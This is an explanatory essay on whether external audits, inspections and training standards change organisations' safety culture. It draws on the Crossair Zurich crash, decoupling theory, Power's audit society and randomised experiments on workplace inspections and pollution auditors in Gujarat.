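# Whether external audits and training standards can change an organisation's safety culture

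## What safety culture is, and what an outside audit or training standard demands

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions, values and habits that determine how much weight safety gets against an organisation's other goals, such as output, cost and speed. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in a review of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and people in aviation, offshore oil, railways and health care have since adopted it. When investigators trace an accident to juniors who did not challenge their seniors, regulators, customers and industry bodies often respond by demanding more training or sending outsiders to check. It is an open question whether such demands change how people behave and what they take for granted, or only what the organisation can show on paper. The question now also concerns frontier AI developers, the companies that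 train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

### The Crossair crash near Zurich

On the night of 24 November 2001, Crossair flight 3597 from Berlin was descending towards Zurich in poor visibility. The approach gave the pilots guidance on direction but not on height, so they had to stop descending at a minimum altitude of 2,390 feet unless they could see the runway or its lights. At that altitude the commander said that he could see the ground and that they were continuing. The copilot said quietly, "Two four", meaning 2,400 feet. There is no record of the copilot saying or doing anything for the next 24 seconds, until the commander called for a go-around. The aircraft hit a wooded hill about four kilometres short of the runway, and 24 of the 33 people on board died.

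Both pilots held valid licences and had taken courses in crew resource management (CRM), which teaches crews to share information, challenge each other and use everyone's knowledge. The commander had passed his latest six-monthly check a month before the accident. The Swiss Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Final Report No. 1793* lists two causes, the commander's deliberate descent and the copilot's failure to intervene. It concludes that the crew had not adequately applied the CRM course in everyday practice.

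Fear of a superior does not fully explain the copilot's silence. Earlier in the flight he had pointed out that the speed was creeping into the red, and the commander apologised and corrected it. Minutes before the crash the copilot proposed a different navigation mode, and the commander gave way. The investigators thought the commander's calmness may have been a main reason for the silence, because it suggested that he was experienced and knew what he was doing. Checklist work had also left the copilot about 15 seconds to regain his understanding of the approach. The investigators assumed from his training that he was able to recognise the error, but they could not establish that he did.

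An inspector who had read only the documents would have found a qualified crew whose duties included monitoring each other. Practice, meaning what people do in their daily work, was looser than the procedures, and the investigators found that other Crossair crews strayed from them too. No file recorded what the copilot took for granted about correcting a commander with forty times his flying hours. The commander's check sheets met the regulator's requirements, but the investigators judged their contents unreliable, and the examiners who filled them in were pilots employed by the airline. The Swiss regulator had never carried out an operational audit of Crossair, so the crash doesn't test whether audits work, but it does show how much a crew's conduct can differ from what its certificates suggest.

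### Definitions, and three levels of culture

The IAEA's advisory group introduced the term "safety culture" without defining it. In *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants. The group admitted that attitudes are intangible and proposed to judge them by tangible signs. It also warned that good practices "are not sufficient if applied mechanically", and predicted that everyone in the industry would respond to its description by saying they already did all this.

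The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts more stress on conduct. Its *Understanding the Relationship Between Safety Culture and SMS Maturity* (2026) defines safety culture as the "shared values, actions, and behaviors" that show a commitment to safety over competing goals. (SMS stands for safety management system, an organisation's formal arrangements for finding and controlling hazards.) The FAA advises observers to "look beyond the manuals and company policies."

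Much of the research goes back to Edgar Schein, a theorist of organisations, whose scheme a committee sets out in the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), a report by the US scientific advisory body. Schein divided culture into three levels:

- **Artefacts** are what a visitor can see, such as office layout, styles of communication, and who gets rewarded or punished.
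- **Espoused values** are what the organisation declares in mission statements and written policies.
- **Shared assumptions** are beliefs that a group has acquired by coping with past problems and now holds so deeply that its members can hardly put them into words.

Artefacts are the easiest to change and assumptions the hardest. *Nuclear Safety Culture*, from nuclearsafety.info, reproduces Schein's advice for uncovering assumptions, which is to look for places where behaviour contradicts declared values and then ask what drives the behaviour. At Crossair, the contradiction would have been that the copilot was supposed to catch the commander's errors but did not try to on the night.

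Regulators have mostly followed another theorist, James Reason. According to the National Academies committee, Reason cared more about what an organisation has and does than about what it is. This approach is practical because an inspector can check a reporting system and watch a shift at work but cannot directly observe assumptions. A measure can therefore succeed by the regulators' definition of safety culture but fail by Schein's.

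### Ten traits

*A Harmonized Safety Culture Model* (IAEA, 2020) is the most widely shared list of the traits of a healthy safety culture. It is a working document that grew out of efforts to reconcile competing lists from the IAEA, the nuclear operators' associations and the US nuclear regulator. The FAA has adopted the model to survey its own staff and oversee the companies it regulates.

| Trait | What people do where the trait is present |
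| --- | --- |
| Individual responsibility | They know the standards, keep to them and feel personally answerable for safety |
| Questioning attitude | They look out for anomalies and doubtful assumptions, stop when unsure, and voice the doubt |
| Communication | They pass information up as freely as down, and leaders give reasons for decisions |
| Leader responsibility | Leaders put safety first in what they decide, and spend time where the work happens |
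| Decision-making | They decide systematically, and establish that a step is safe before taking it |
| Respectful work environment | They trust one another and take differing opinions seriously |
| Continuous learning | They train, assess themselves and learn from their own and others' experience |
| Problem identification and resolution | They report small problems early, find the causes and fix them |
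| Raising concerns | They report dangers without fear of retaliation, and at least one confidential route bypasses line management |
| Work planning | They plan and control jobs so that safety margins stay intact |

The drafters say the model is not a checklist, and its traits differ widely in how much documentary evidence they leave. An auditor can check whether a confidential reporting route exists, and an organisation can easily produce a training log. A questioning attitude, the trait a copilot at minimum altitude most needs, leaves almost no evidence until a situation calls for it. Questioning attitude and decision-making are also the only two traits for which *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions* (Beckel, Yetter and Worthington, 2026) found no intervention studies in the literature from 2001 to 2025, though its targeted search may have missed some.

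### Safety climate

Safety climate is what employees say about safety priorities when surveyed at a given time. Researchers use it as a measurable sign of safety culture. The National Academies' *Safety Culture*, a 2016 chapter on offshore oil and gas, describes how workers form these views by watching what managers do when production and safety conflict, which they trust over the written policy. It also reports a consistent finding that senior executives rate their organisation's safety culture higher than middle managers and front-line staff do, so an auditor who mostly interviews executives will hear a more favourable account.

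Surveys capture only the surface of a culture at one moment, and their results depend on who answers. When the FAA surveyed its aviation safety office in late 2023, 37 per cent of staff replied, compared with 70 per cent or more in the US nuclear regulator's surveys. FAA officials concluded that employees felt free to speak up, but those who did not may have been less likely to respond.

### Hierarchy and silence

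Hierarchical norms are a group's unwritten rules that juniors defer to seniors and do not question, correct or bypass them. An authority gradient is the difference in standing between two particular people that makes it harder for the junior one to object. Between the Crossair commander and copilot, the gap in age and experience made the gradient steep. The commander made it steeper that evening by lecturing the copilot for two minutes on how to read a runway report, which the copilot had just read more or less correctly. Power distance is a survey measure of how far people in a country or group accept unequal power as normal. It describes averages, so it cannot be used to predict what a particular copilot will do.

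Junior staff may not be able to explain their own silence. In January 2009 a cargo plane crashed short of the runway at Lubbock, Texas, and both pilots survived. The first officer had asked about abandoning the landing, and the captain had told her no. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit safety organisation, she told investigators that she had trusted him to have a good reason, that she remained worried and felt she should have asked again, and that she "did not know why she did not say anything." The investigators blamed a steep authority gradient. They also cited a 1992 report on 249 British airline pilots in which, according to the Foundation, nearly 40 per cent of first officers admitted having kept safety concerns to themselves.

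An authority gradient can also influence a junior's judgement before they consider whether to speak up. *How does the cockpit pecking order impact decision making during the final approach*, from the AXA Research Fund, describes an experiment in which first officers heard an invented story about their captain's willingness to take risks. They decided privately whether to land, then decided again after learning the captain's choice. Comparing the two decisions isolates the captain's influence, which was strong when landing was moderately risky.

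Encouraging people to voice doubts is compatible with a chain of command. In 1991 the IAEA group's document asked for both "strong lines of authority" and a questioning attitude, and the 2020 model pairs clearly assigned decision rights with a duty to voice doubts. Code7700's *Authority Gradient* rejects the common advice that the gradient should be flat. It classes a flat gradient as dysfunctional, along with a steep one and an inverted one, in which the first officer is effectively in charge. A captain can make the final decision and still hear every warning. The Lubbock captain had the right to refuse a go-around, but he lacked a second call from a colleague who was still worried.

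### What the outsiders check

In an external audit, outsiders check an organisation's documents, systems or work against a stated standard. The organisation usually chooses and pays the auditor, although a customer may do either. If the auditor finds a gap, management submits a plan to close it. The organisation can lose a certificate or a contract if the gap stays open.

An inspection is an external check by a public authority that can order changes or impose penalties. Taxes or compulsory fees from licence holders pay for it. The authority can ground an airline or shut a plant, but it seldom does, and safety does not depend on that threat alone. In a 2015 order on enforcement reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, FAA officials acknowledged that aviation safety depends largely on voluntary compliance.

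In a peer assessment, experienced staff from other organisations in the same industry watch the work and question the people doing it. Members of an industry body typically fund the assessments through their dues and lend staff to carry them out. Managers usually receive the findings in confidence, so the main penalty is embarrassment in front of people whose opinion they value.

A training standard is an outside requirement that sets what staff must learn, how they learn it, and how examiners test their competence. Employers generally pay the cost of meeting it. Staff who fail must retrain or stop doing the job, and an employer whose programme falls short can lose permission to run it. Much depends on who does the testing. After the Swiss regulator handed periodic checks to examiners employed by the airline Crossair, they seldom recorded criticism of one of the airline's commanders for well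 over a decade. Instructors on a later course, some from other parts of aviation, then noted basic weaknesses in his flying, and he failed the course twice.

### Four questions that evidence can answer

Asking whether an audit or a training standard "works" runs together four effects, and each calls for its own kind of study.

1. **Does the measure change documents?** A comparison of manuals, certificates and training records before and after will show it. This is the easiest effect to prove and the least informative alone, because an organisation can adopt a rule formally while daily work goes on as before, which researchers call decoupling.
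2. **Does it change practice?** Somebody has to watch the work, ideally after researchers have assigned the measure to some workplaces at random and not to others. Simulators help. So do schemes in which trained observers sit in on ordinary flights and record errors anonymously and without penalty. Observation during an announced audit is worth less, since people behave better when they know an assessor is present.
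3. **Does it change outcomes, such as injuries and crashes?** Serious accidents are too rare for any one organisation's record to settle this. Field experiments across many workplaces can isolate an effect on common injuries. For catastrophes there are mainly national statistics and histories of reform, where much else changes at the same time.
4. **Does it change shared assumptions?** No instrument reads these directly. Long observation and interviews come closest, and climate surveys give a partial sign. Accident investigators can uncover assumptions in great detail, but only in organisations where something went wrong, so their reports can establish that certificates and silence coexisted without showing how often they do.

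Each question needs to be answered again some time after the auditors or trainers have left. Follow-up periods in this field tend to be short, and the results are mixed. Beckel and colleagues describe a programme of weekly feedback to supervisors on how often they talked about safety, after which workers' use of earplugs rose and was still high five months later. They also describe training for nursing-home supervisors that raised staff compliance with safety rules at six months, but the gain was gone at twelve.

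## Theories of how a requirement reaches culture, or stops at the paperwork

A regulator's rule has to pass through several groups of people before it makes anyone safer. Nævestad, Storesund Hesjevoll and Elvik (2021), in *How can regulatory authorities improve safety in organizations by influencing safety culture?*, reviewed studies of regulators who tried to influence safety culture in aviation, shipping, rail, road transport and Norwegian petroleum. They identified six relationships through which such an attempt must work to reduce accidents. These are between rules and regulators, regulators and companies, managers and employees, shared ways of thinking and shared ways of acting, safety culture and safety behaviour, and safety behaviour and accidents. An attempt can succeed or fail at each of them. The model is conceptual, so a regulator can use it to look for weak points but not to learn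 how often each one fails.

### Six links between a rule and an accident

A rule has no effect until the regulator's staff understand it and are willing to use it. The Swedish Transport Agency made safety culture part of its regulatory strategy, but Nævestad and Phillips (2018), in *The relevance of safety culture as a regulatory concept and management strategy*, found a strong focus on it only in aviation and rail, with little explicit focus in shipping and none in road transport. The paper lists eight factors to explain the difference, including the regulators' competence and resources, the laws they work under, and the trust between them and the companies. Regulators also have their own safety culture, which has attracted more attention since the 2011 Fukushima accident, according to McBride (2021) in *The Safety Culture of the Regulator*. An inspector may hesitate to confront a powerful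 company, much as a copilot may hesitate to correct a captain. Researchers look for some qualities in regulators that they do not look for in operating companies, and *Is a good reputation a dangerous thing?* mentions independence and moral courage among them.

Companies interpret safety requirements under commercial pressure. *One size fits all?* (Størkersen, Antonsen and Kongsvik, 2016) traced the International Safety Management Code from the regulator's office to the ship's crew, through interviews with 47 people at two Norwegian authorities and several operators of high-speed passenger vessels. The code, mandatory worldwide since 1998, requires shipowners to create their own safety management systems. Norwegian counties hire private companies to run coastal routes, and competition law obliges them to choose the cheapest bidder if the offers are otherwise equal. Most counties also fine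 the operator whenever a vessel misses its timetable. A bidder who pays for extra safety measures is likely to lose the contract, so companies have good reason to aim for the legal minimum. They can also misread what the regulator wants. According to *Regulating the Intangible*, when Norway's petroleum regulator demanded a sound culture across the whole organisation, oil companies responded largely with programmes aimed at the attitudes of front-line workers.

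Managers then have to turn the requirement into instructions that employees know and accept. Earlier shipping studies reviewed by Størkersen and colleagues describe procedures so numerous or complicated that crews struggle to find the one they need. They also describe written systems that conflict with seafarers' idea of good seamanship, a mixture of professional knowledge, pride and common sense learned on the job. Companies can reduce both problems by involving crews in revising the procedures.

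Employees may follow a rule without adopting the reasoning behind it. A shipowners' federation wrote that the safety code was meant to replace "unthinking" compliance with "thinking" self-regulation, but a crew can complete every checklist before departure only because inspectors will read them. Employees can also accept the reasoning without acting on it. The first officer in the Lubbock crash did not ask again about abandoning the landing, although she believed she should have.

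People with sound safety beliefs and habits still need time, staff and equipment to act on them. Størkersen and colleagues conclude that the code mainly helps prevent personal injuries, and only where crews have enough time and resources and the procedures fit their professional values.

Safer behaviour may prevent a different kind of accident from the one the regulator fears most. Norwegian records for 2000 to 2014 show 2,704 personal injuries on passenger ships and 938 ship accidents, such as groundings, fires and collisions with quays. Injuries fell considerably while ship accidents rose. Most injuries happen during jobs such as loading, mooring, cooking and maintenance, and only 15 of the 2,704 happened on the bridge during navigation. A crew can therefore become much more careful on deck without reducing the risk of running aground.

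Størkersen and colleagues suspect that the code may even have made navigation worse, because procedures and paperwork get in the way of safety-critical tasks. In a doctoral thesis, Størkersen likewise argues that the burden of documentation makes it harder for the people in charge of operations to concentrate on their main job. The interviews make this plausible but cannot establish it, because the researchers did not ask about the different types of accident and had no comparison group of ships outside the code. They acknowledge that automation, smaller crews and changes in reporting may explain part of the divergence, but doubt that these explain all of it.

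A chain of this length is fragile even if each link usually holds. If, for illustration, each of the six links had a probability of 0.8 of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Making one link perfect would raise this only to 33 per cent. For the chain to hold 80 per cent of the time, each link would have to hold about 96 per cent of the time.

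However, the links are probably not independent. A chief executive who cares about safety is likely to improve the company's reading of a rule, the instructions that managers give and the time that staff have to follow them. Harsh price competition can damage all three. When links tend to hold or fail together, the chain holds more than 26 per cent of the time, up to a maximum of 80 per cent if all six always hold or fail together. Links can also work against each other, as when stricter documentation gets a company to comply but distracts its navigators. With enough such conflicts, the chain might never hold. A figure of 0.8 per link is therefore compatible with any overall figure from 0 to 80 per cent, so the illustration is no basis for a forecast.

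### Decoupling

Requirements can stop at the paperwork even when nobody means to cheat. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, observe that to survive, organisations need the confidence of governments, customers, courts and the public as well as efficient work. Organisations earn that confidence partly by having the departments, programmes and procedures that people expect of a proper organisation. Meyer and Rowan call these expectations myths because people take their value for granted without checking whether they improve results. Safety programmes are among their examples.

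General rules often do not suit the specific situation, and rules from different outside bodies can contradict each other. Enforcing them all strictly would mostly produce a public record of inconsistencies. Managers could instead refuse the rules, admit cynically that the rules do not fit, or promise reform, but each of these would reduce the organisation's legitimacy. Decoupling is easier. Managers keep the formal structure but let staff do the work as circumstances require. They set vague goals, delegate to professionals and avoid collecting data on results. People assume that others are acting competently and in good faith, and overlook signs to the contrary. Meyer and Rowan do not regard this as fraud, since staff who believe in the organisation often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

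Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies also often accept credentials at face value, because doing so is more stable and certain than inspecting. The Swiss regulator's reliance on check sheets filled in by Crossair's own pilots fits this description. Meyer and Rowan also argue that inspection threatens a decoupled organisation, because inspectors can uncover what everyone has been overlooking. They predict that such organisations will try to minimise inspection or turn it into a ceremony. Outside checks may still be useful, and if the theory is right, an organisation's resistance to a particular check is some evidence that the check would examine how the work is actually done.

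It is uncertain how far the theory applies to dangerous industries. Meyer and Rowan's essay was theoretical and drew many of its examples from schools, hospitals and universities. They expected more decoupling where outsiders find it hard to judge what an organisation produces than where customers can judge for themselves. Airline passengers can easily judge punctuality but not the risk of a crash, since a careless airline and a careful one may both go for years without an accident. Decoupling should therefore be more likely for rules against rare disasters than for rules about everyday service.

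Meyer and Rowan describe a gap between policy and practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that a gap between means and ends, where people follow a policy that does not serve its goal, has become more common and more consequential. An airline that files attendance sheets for a course on speaking up that it never ran has the first kind of gap, and an auditor can discover this by talking to a few pilots. If the airline trains every pilot and its copilots still stay silent, it has the second kind. The auditor will find nothing wrong, because the airline has done everything the standard requires.

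According to Bromley and Powell, organisations that monitor activities with an unclear connection to their goals develop increasingly complex structures, reform themselves constantly and often divert resources from their core work. Making practice match policy can also weaken the link between what an organisation does and what it is trying to achieve. Regulators who want to be certain of compliance tend to favour concrete, uniform rules with strong penalties, which leave staff less freedom to deal with situations the rule-makers did not foresee.

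### Becoming auditable

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, adds that audits change the organisations that undergo them. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) argued that people expect more of audits than auditors can deliver, and that audits often have harmful side effects because they impose values of their own. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) described how this happens inside an organisation. Managers make the organisation auditable by building control systems and reporting structures that an outsider can inspect. Staff then maintain an audit trail day to day, keeping the records that let an outsider trace a reported result back to its source. They may know that the resulting accounts distort their work, but after producing them repeatedly, they come to treat them as the facts of performance and extend the same methods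 to new areas without anyone requiring it.

If Power is right, an outside demand can change what people take for granted in a way the regulator did not intend. Staff may come to assume that safety is whatever the records contain. Suppose a company has to show that it encourages speaking up, so it starts counting calls to a confidential hotline. Managers may read a rising count as proof of openness, although the count doesn't include a junior's objection in the middle of a job. Størkersen's thesis describes something similar at sea. Because companies have to adopt systems that auditors can easily check, the safety code's parts on documentation and verification overwhelm its core paragraphs, and this can complicate the procedures that crews use.

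Power concedes that auditing can also strengthen a value by making it visible and giving people a way to act on it. A company that has to record near misses, for instance, may start discussing events that its managers used to hear about only by chance. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) addresses three criticisms of the original thesis: it concentrated on the United Kingdom, it lacked a mechanism, and it tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the effect in question. The audit trail model responds to these criticisms and supplies a mechanism. The sampling problem matters more to anyone deciding whether to impose an audit, because they cannot tell from a collection of harmful audits what proportion of all audits do harm.

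### Whether practice or assumptions change first

Researchers disagree about whether people's beliefs change once they follow a requirement in their daily work, rather than only on paper. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written books on the Texas City refinery explosion and the Macondo oil-well blowout, thinks they do. In *Why 'safety cultures' don't work*, he argues that companies waste money on campaigns to change how workers feel about safety and should control what workers do instead. His main example is seat belts. Drivers who wore them once seemed fussy, and statistics persuaded few others to wear them. When many countries made belts compulsory, people complained but complied, formed the habit, and eventually came to think that wearing a belt was sensible. Hopkins sees the same sequence in drilling, where a missing finger used to be a badge of honour in some places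 until managers insisted on safer conduct.

Hopkins also argues against relying on attitudes because people learn mainly from experience, and hardly anyone has experienced a major accident. A drilling crew that relies on one barrier against a blowout, where it should have two or three, will usually avoid a blowout and conclude that one is enough. Managers should therefore count early warnings, as air traffic controllers do whenever two aircraft come closer than the required distance. Drilling companies could record each "kick" (a temporary loss of control of a well) and how long the crew takes to notice it. A month before the Macondo blowout, the drillers took about 30 minutes to recognise a kick, which Hopkins considers far too long.

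This argument assumes that managers or inspectors can see the behaviour they require, that they respond to it consistently, and that people who repeat an action come to believe in it. The first assumption is much safer for seat belts than for speaking up, because a police officer can see an unfastened belt but nobody can see a doubt that a copilot keeps to himself. An airline can partly get round this by turning a judgement into a routine, such as requiring the copilot to call for a go-around whenever the aircraft passes the minimum altitude with no runway in sight. However, a routine only covers situations that someone thought of in advance. It would count against Hopkins if employees dropped a practice soon after years of enforcement ended, or if they kept it up but still thought it pointless.

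In Edgar Schein's theory, a group's assumptions come from coping with past problems. This suggests that people will give up an assumption only after shared experience has shown them that another works better. They will judge what works largely by watching their leaders, and Schein put particular weight on what leaders pay attention to, what they reward and how they react in a crisis. A copilot who has watched captains thank colleagues for interrupting has reason to believe that interrupting is safe, something a certificate can't show. Being publicly humiliated once for interrupting could undo the effect of a week's course.

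Schein's position rests on the premises that groups learn assumptions from experience and that employees learn more from leaders' conduct than from documents. The second has some support from the National Academies' finding that offshore workers trust what managers do over written policy. Schein's position would be hard to defend if an outside requirement changed both conduct and beliefs, and the change lasted, under leaders who stayed in their posts and remained indifferent to safety. A defender of Schein could explain any lasting change by supposing that the leaders must have changed too, so researchers would have to measure the leaders' conduct separately and decide beforehand what would count as indifference.

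Despite this contrast, Hopkins and Schein partly agree. Both think that change has to come from the top, and Hopkins praises BP for giving its safety experts a strong voice in the boardroom after Macondo. In Schein's theory, a group must adapt to outside pressures, and *Regulating the Intangible* points out that regulation is one of them. They disagree about how much an outsider can achieve if it can compel behaviour but can't make an organisation's leaders care. Hopkins gives regulators a crucial role because companies have to listen to them, whereas on Schein's account employees would soon notice that their leaders were only complying.

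*The limits of soft safety regulation* (2022), a study of Swedish transport, found that sectors legally required to have safety management systems also worked on culture, for instance by encouraging reporting and involving staff. The road sector has no such requirement and did not focus on culture. This suggests that companies need working systems before they can do much about culture, which supports Hopkins's view. But the sectors also differ in business structure and in how regulators treat competition, so the legal requirement may not explain the difference in their work on culture.

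The French railway group SNCF is a more awkward case for Hopkins. In *Safety Cultures, Safety Models*, by Gilbert, Journé and colleagues, industry representatives describe how SNCF reviewed its safety policies after serious accidents. In the review, SNCF questioned its top-down style of management, in which managers concentrated on compliance with rules and believed in the benefits of punishment. It then set out to transform the safety culture of its 155,000 employees, without being sure whether safety management was the starting point, the result, or both. If enforcing rules reliably produced the right attitudes, SNCF should not have needed this programme. Hopkins could answer that SNCF enforced the wrong rules, since he wants managers to look for precursors of disaster.

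### Whether regulators should name culture at all

In 2013 Grote and Weichbrodt urged regulators to "stay away from safety culture and stick to rules instead". Regulators cannot easily prescribe, monitor or enforce norms and assumptions, they argued, but can access and change the parts of a safety management system. For example, an inspector can check whether a company investigates its near misses, and order it to start if it doesn't. But researchers have no agreed definition of culture, a company cannot know whether its culture complies, and a penalty for having the wrong culture would be hard to defend.

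Talk of culture may also do harm. Another researcher, Kringen, warned in the same year that the word's vagueness can draw attention away from practical problems. Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik (2015), in *'Culture' as a tool and stumbling block for learning*, add that blaming a "poor culture" may end the search for an accident's causes too early and push companies towards simply enforcing compliance.

*Regulating the Intangible* argues that a regulator can use a requirement well without auditing it. Norway's culture clause gives officials a legal basis for raising matters that rules about equipment and procedures do not cover. One official described asking top managers what information they had about how safe their operations really were. The managers could point only to monthly accident statistics. Vague terms are not unusual in safety law. The same Norwegian regulations require all activities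 to be "prudent", and international shipping rules refer to "good seamanship".

The evidence for this reply comes from 21 interviews with officials and company representatives, none of them front-line workers. The interviews show that the clause changed what regulators asked and what companies discussed, but they can't show whether juniors became more willing to object. Some companies would have run their culture programmes anyway. The two sides also agree on a good deal, because Norwegian officials have deliberately avoided basing orders on the clause. They disagree about whether an unenforced requirement starts useful conversations or only takes up time that inspectors could spend on design and equipment.

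Regulators who do take on culture can use rules or advice. *Strategies regulatory authorities can use to influence safety culture in organizations* (Nævestad, Hesjevoll and colleagues, 2019) reviews experience from Norwegian petroleum, North American rail and the nuclear industry, and identifies five rule-based and six advisory strategies. Regulators may introduce new rules or audit a company's culture, or they may provide information or help companies measure their own culture.

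Rules reach companies that would rather do nothing, but these are also the companies most likely to produce whatever the auditors look at and change little else. Advice gives a company less reason to pretend, since no penalty depends on its answers, though an unwilling company can ignore it. The Swedish experience suggests that advice works better when it is added to legal duties than when it replaces them. But if a regulator helps companies survey their staff and later uses the results to punish them, the answers to the next survey are likely to be less honest.

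## Experiments on inspections and auditors

It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether compulsory checks do more than improve paperwork, because regulators often send inspectors to workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint. These workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, so comparing them with uninspected workplaces makes inspections look harmful. A before-and-after comparison can make inspections look useful even if they have no effect, because injury rates tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone visits. Choosing which workplaces to inspect by lottery removes both problems, because a careful workplace is as likely to be picked as a careless one. If the inspected and uninspected groups are both large and the inspected group later has fewer injuries, the inspections are the most likely reason.

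### Injuries after random inspections

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that it had not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. Both estimates were imprecise, ranging from about 2 to 18 per cent for injuries and from 8 to 51 per cent for costs. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs, sales or creditworthiness.

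Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that the reduction lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. A plant that would otherwise have ten injuries a year would have about nine after an inspection, or roughly five fewer over the five years. Nobody at the plant could detect this from its own records, because a yearly count that averages ten often varies by three or more by chance. A manager may therefore read the records honestly and wrongly conclude that an inspection made no difference.

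Levine and colleagues counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that employers keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order employers to keep fuller ones, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if actual injuries do not. In the late 1980s, the federal regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled.

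The study's design was slightly weaker than that of a randomised controlled trial, though Levine described it as one to Congress. Reviewers at CLEAR, a US Department of Labor initiative that rates the quality of research, note that the researchers did not have the list from which the regulator randomly selected firms, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms to visit, so the comparison group may include firms they decided to skip. CLEAR rated the evidence as moderate and accepted that inspections caused at least part of the decline, because injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

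The same three researchers later studied a federal programme in which the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration listed workplaces with high injury rates. When a local office could not visit its whole list, software chose a random subset for unannounced inspections. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the research, reports in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* that, across 13,251 workplaces, being chosen reduced injuries that kept someone off work by 3 per cent over four years. Inspectors reached about 80 per cent of the chosen workplaces, and among those the reduction was 4 per cent. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 times in 100, slightly above the usual 5-in-100 threshold for statistical significance.

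In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) give a higher estimate for the same programme, that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9 per cent over five years. Part of the gap is probably because the 4 per cent figure does not correct for inspections in the comparison group. By the fourth year after the draw, inspectors had visited 28 per cent of the workplaces that the lottery passed over, according to an appendix by Johnson and colleagues. The federal figures also rely on employers' own reports. An inspection could raise the number of reported injuries by improving the records, or lower it if managers hide injuries to avoid another visit. It is reasonable to conclude that random inspections reduce injuries by a single-figure percentage.

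How long the benefit lasts is less certain. Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below the injury-rate cutoff that the federal programme used to target inspections. These workplaces are much alike, except that inspectors visit far more of those above the cutoff. They found fewer of the more serious injuries in the calendar year after the inspection cycle, mostly in manufacturing, but no effect in later years.

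Even an effect lasting five years would not prove that anyone's assumptions had changed. Levine suggests that firms may have fixed a specific hazard, learned something from the inspector, or become more aware of safety in general. A machine guard fitted after an inspection can protect fingers for years, whatever the operators think about safety. Hopkins would expect attitudes to follow the new habits, but these researchers did not survey workers, so the results can't show whether they did.

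### Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

An auditor, unlike a government inspector, usually depends on the inspected company for the next job. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when that dependence ends. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions in three seasons each year.

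The system had strong formal safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, an audit firm could not keep the same client for more than three years running, and anyone who filed a false report could lose the right to work. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave most of them only a formal review. Industry representatives went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator did not follow them up. Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling describes much of this, though they assumed more good faith.

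The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
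4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The gap between auditors' readings and repeat measurements was widest for particles from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported 7 per cent of plants above the limit, but the repeat measurements put 59 per cent above it. Auditors also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking implausibly low.

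The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new one. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors, since existing auditors reported much more accurately once they had an incentive to.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread around their average.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflate the 0.21 estimate,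 which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped.

The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the worst polluters cleaned up. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70 per cent of cases. For plants less than 50 per cent above the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent of cases. An accurate audit therefore exposed the worst plants to a serious threat, while moderate polluters could carry on much as before.

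The experiment can't isolate the effect of who pays, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. They argue that the parts would have been weak alone. If a central fund paid but plants still chose their auditors, plants could choose lenient ones. If auditors earned more but nobody repeated their measurements, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing results. If auditors were assigned at random but paid too little, they couldn't afford to do the work. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, because the pollution that auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it began. That comparison was not randomised, and other things may have changed at the same time.

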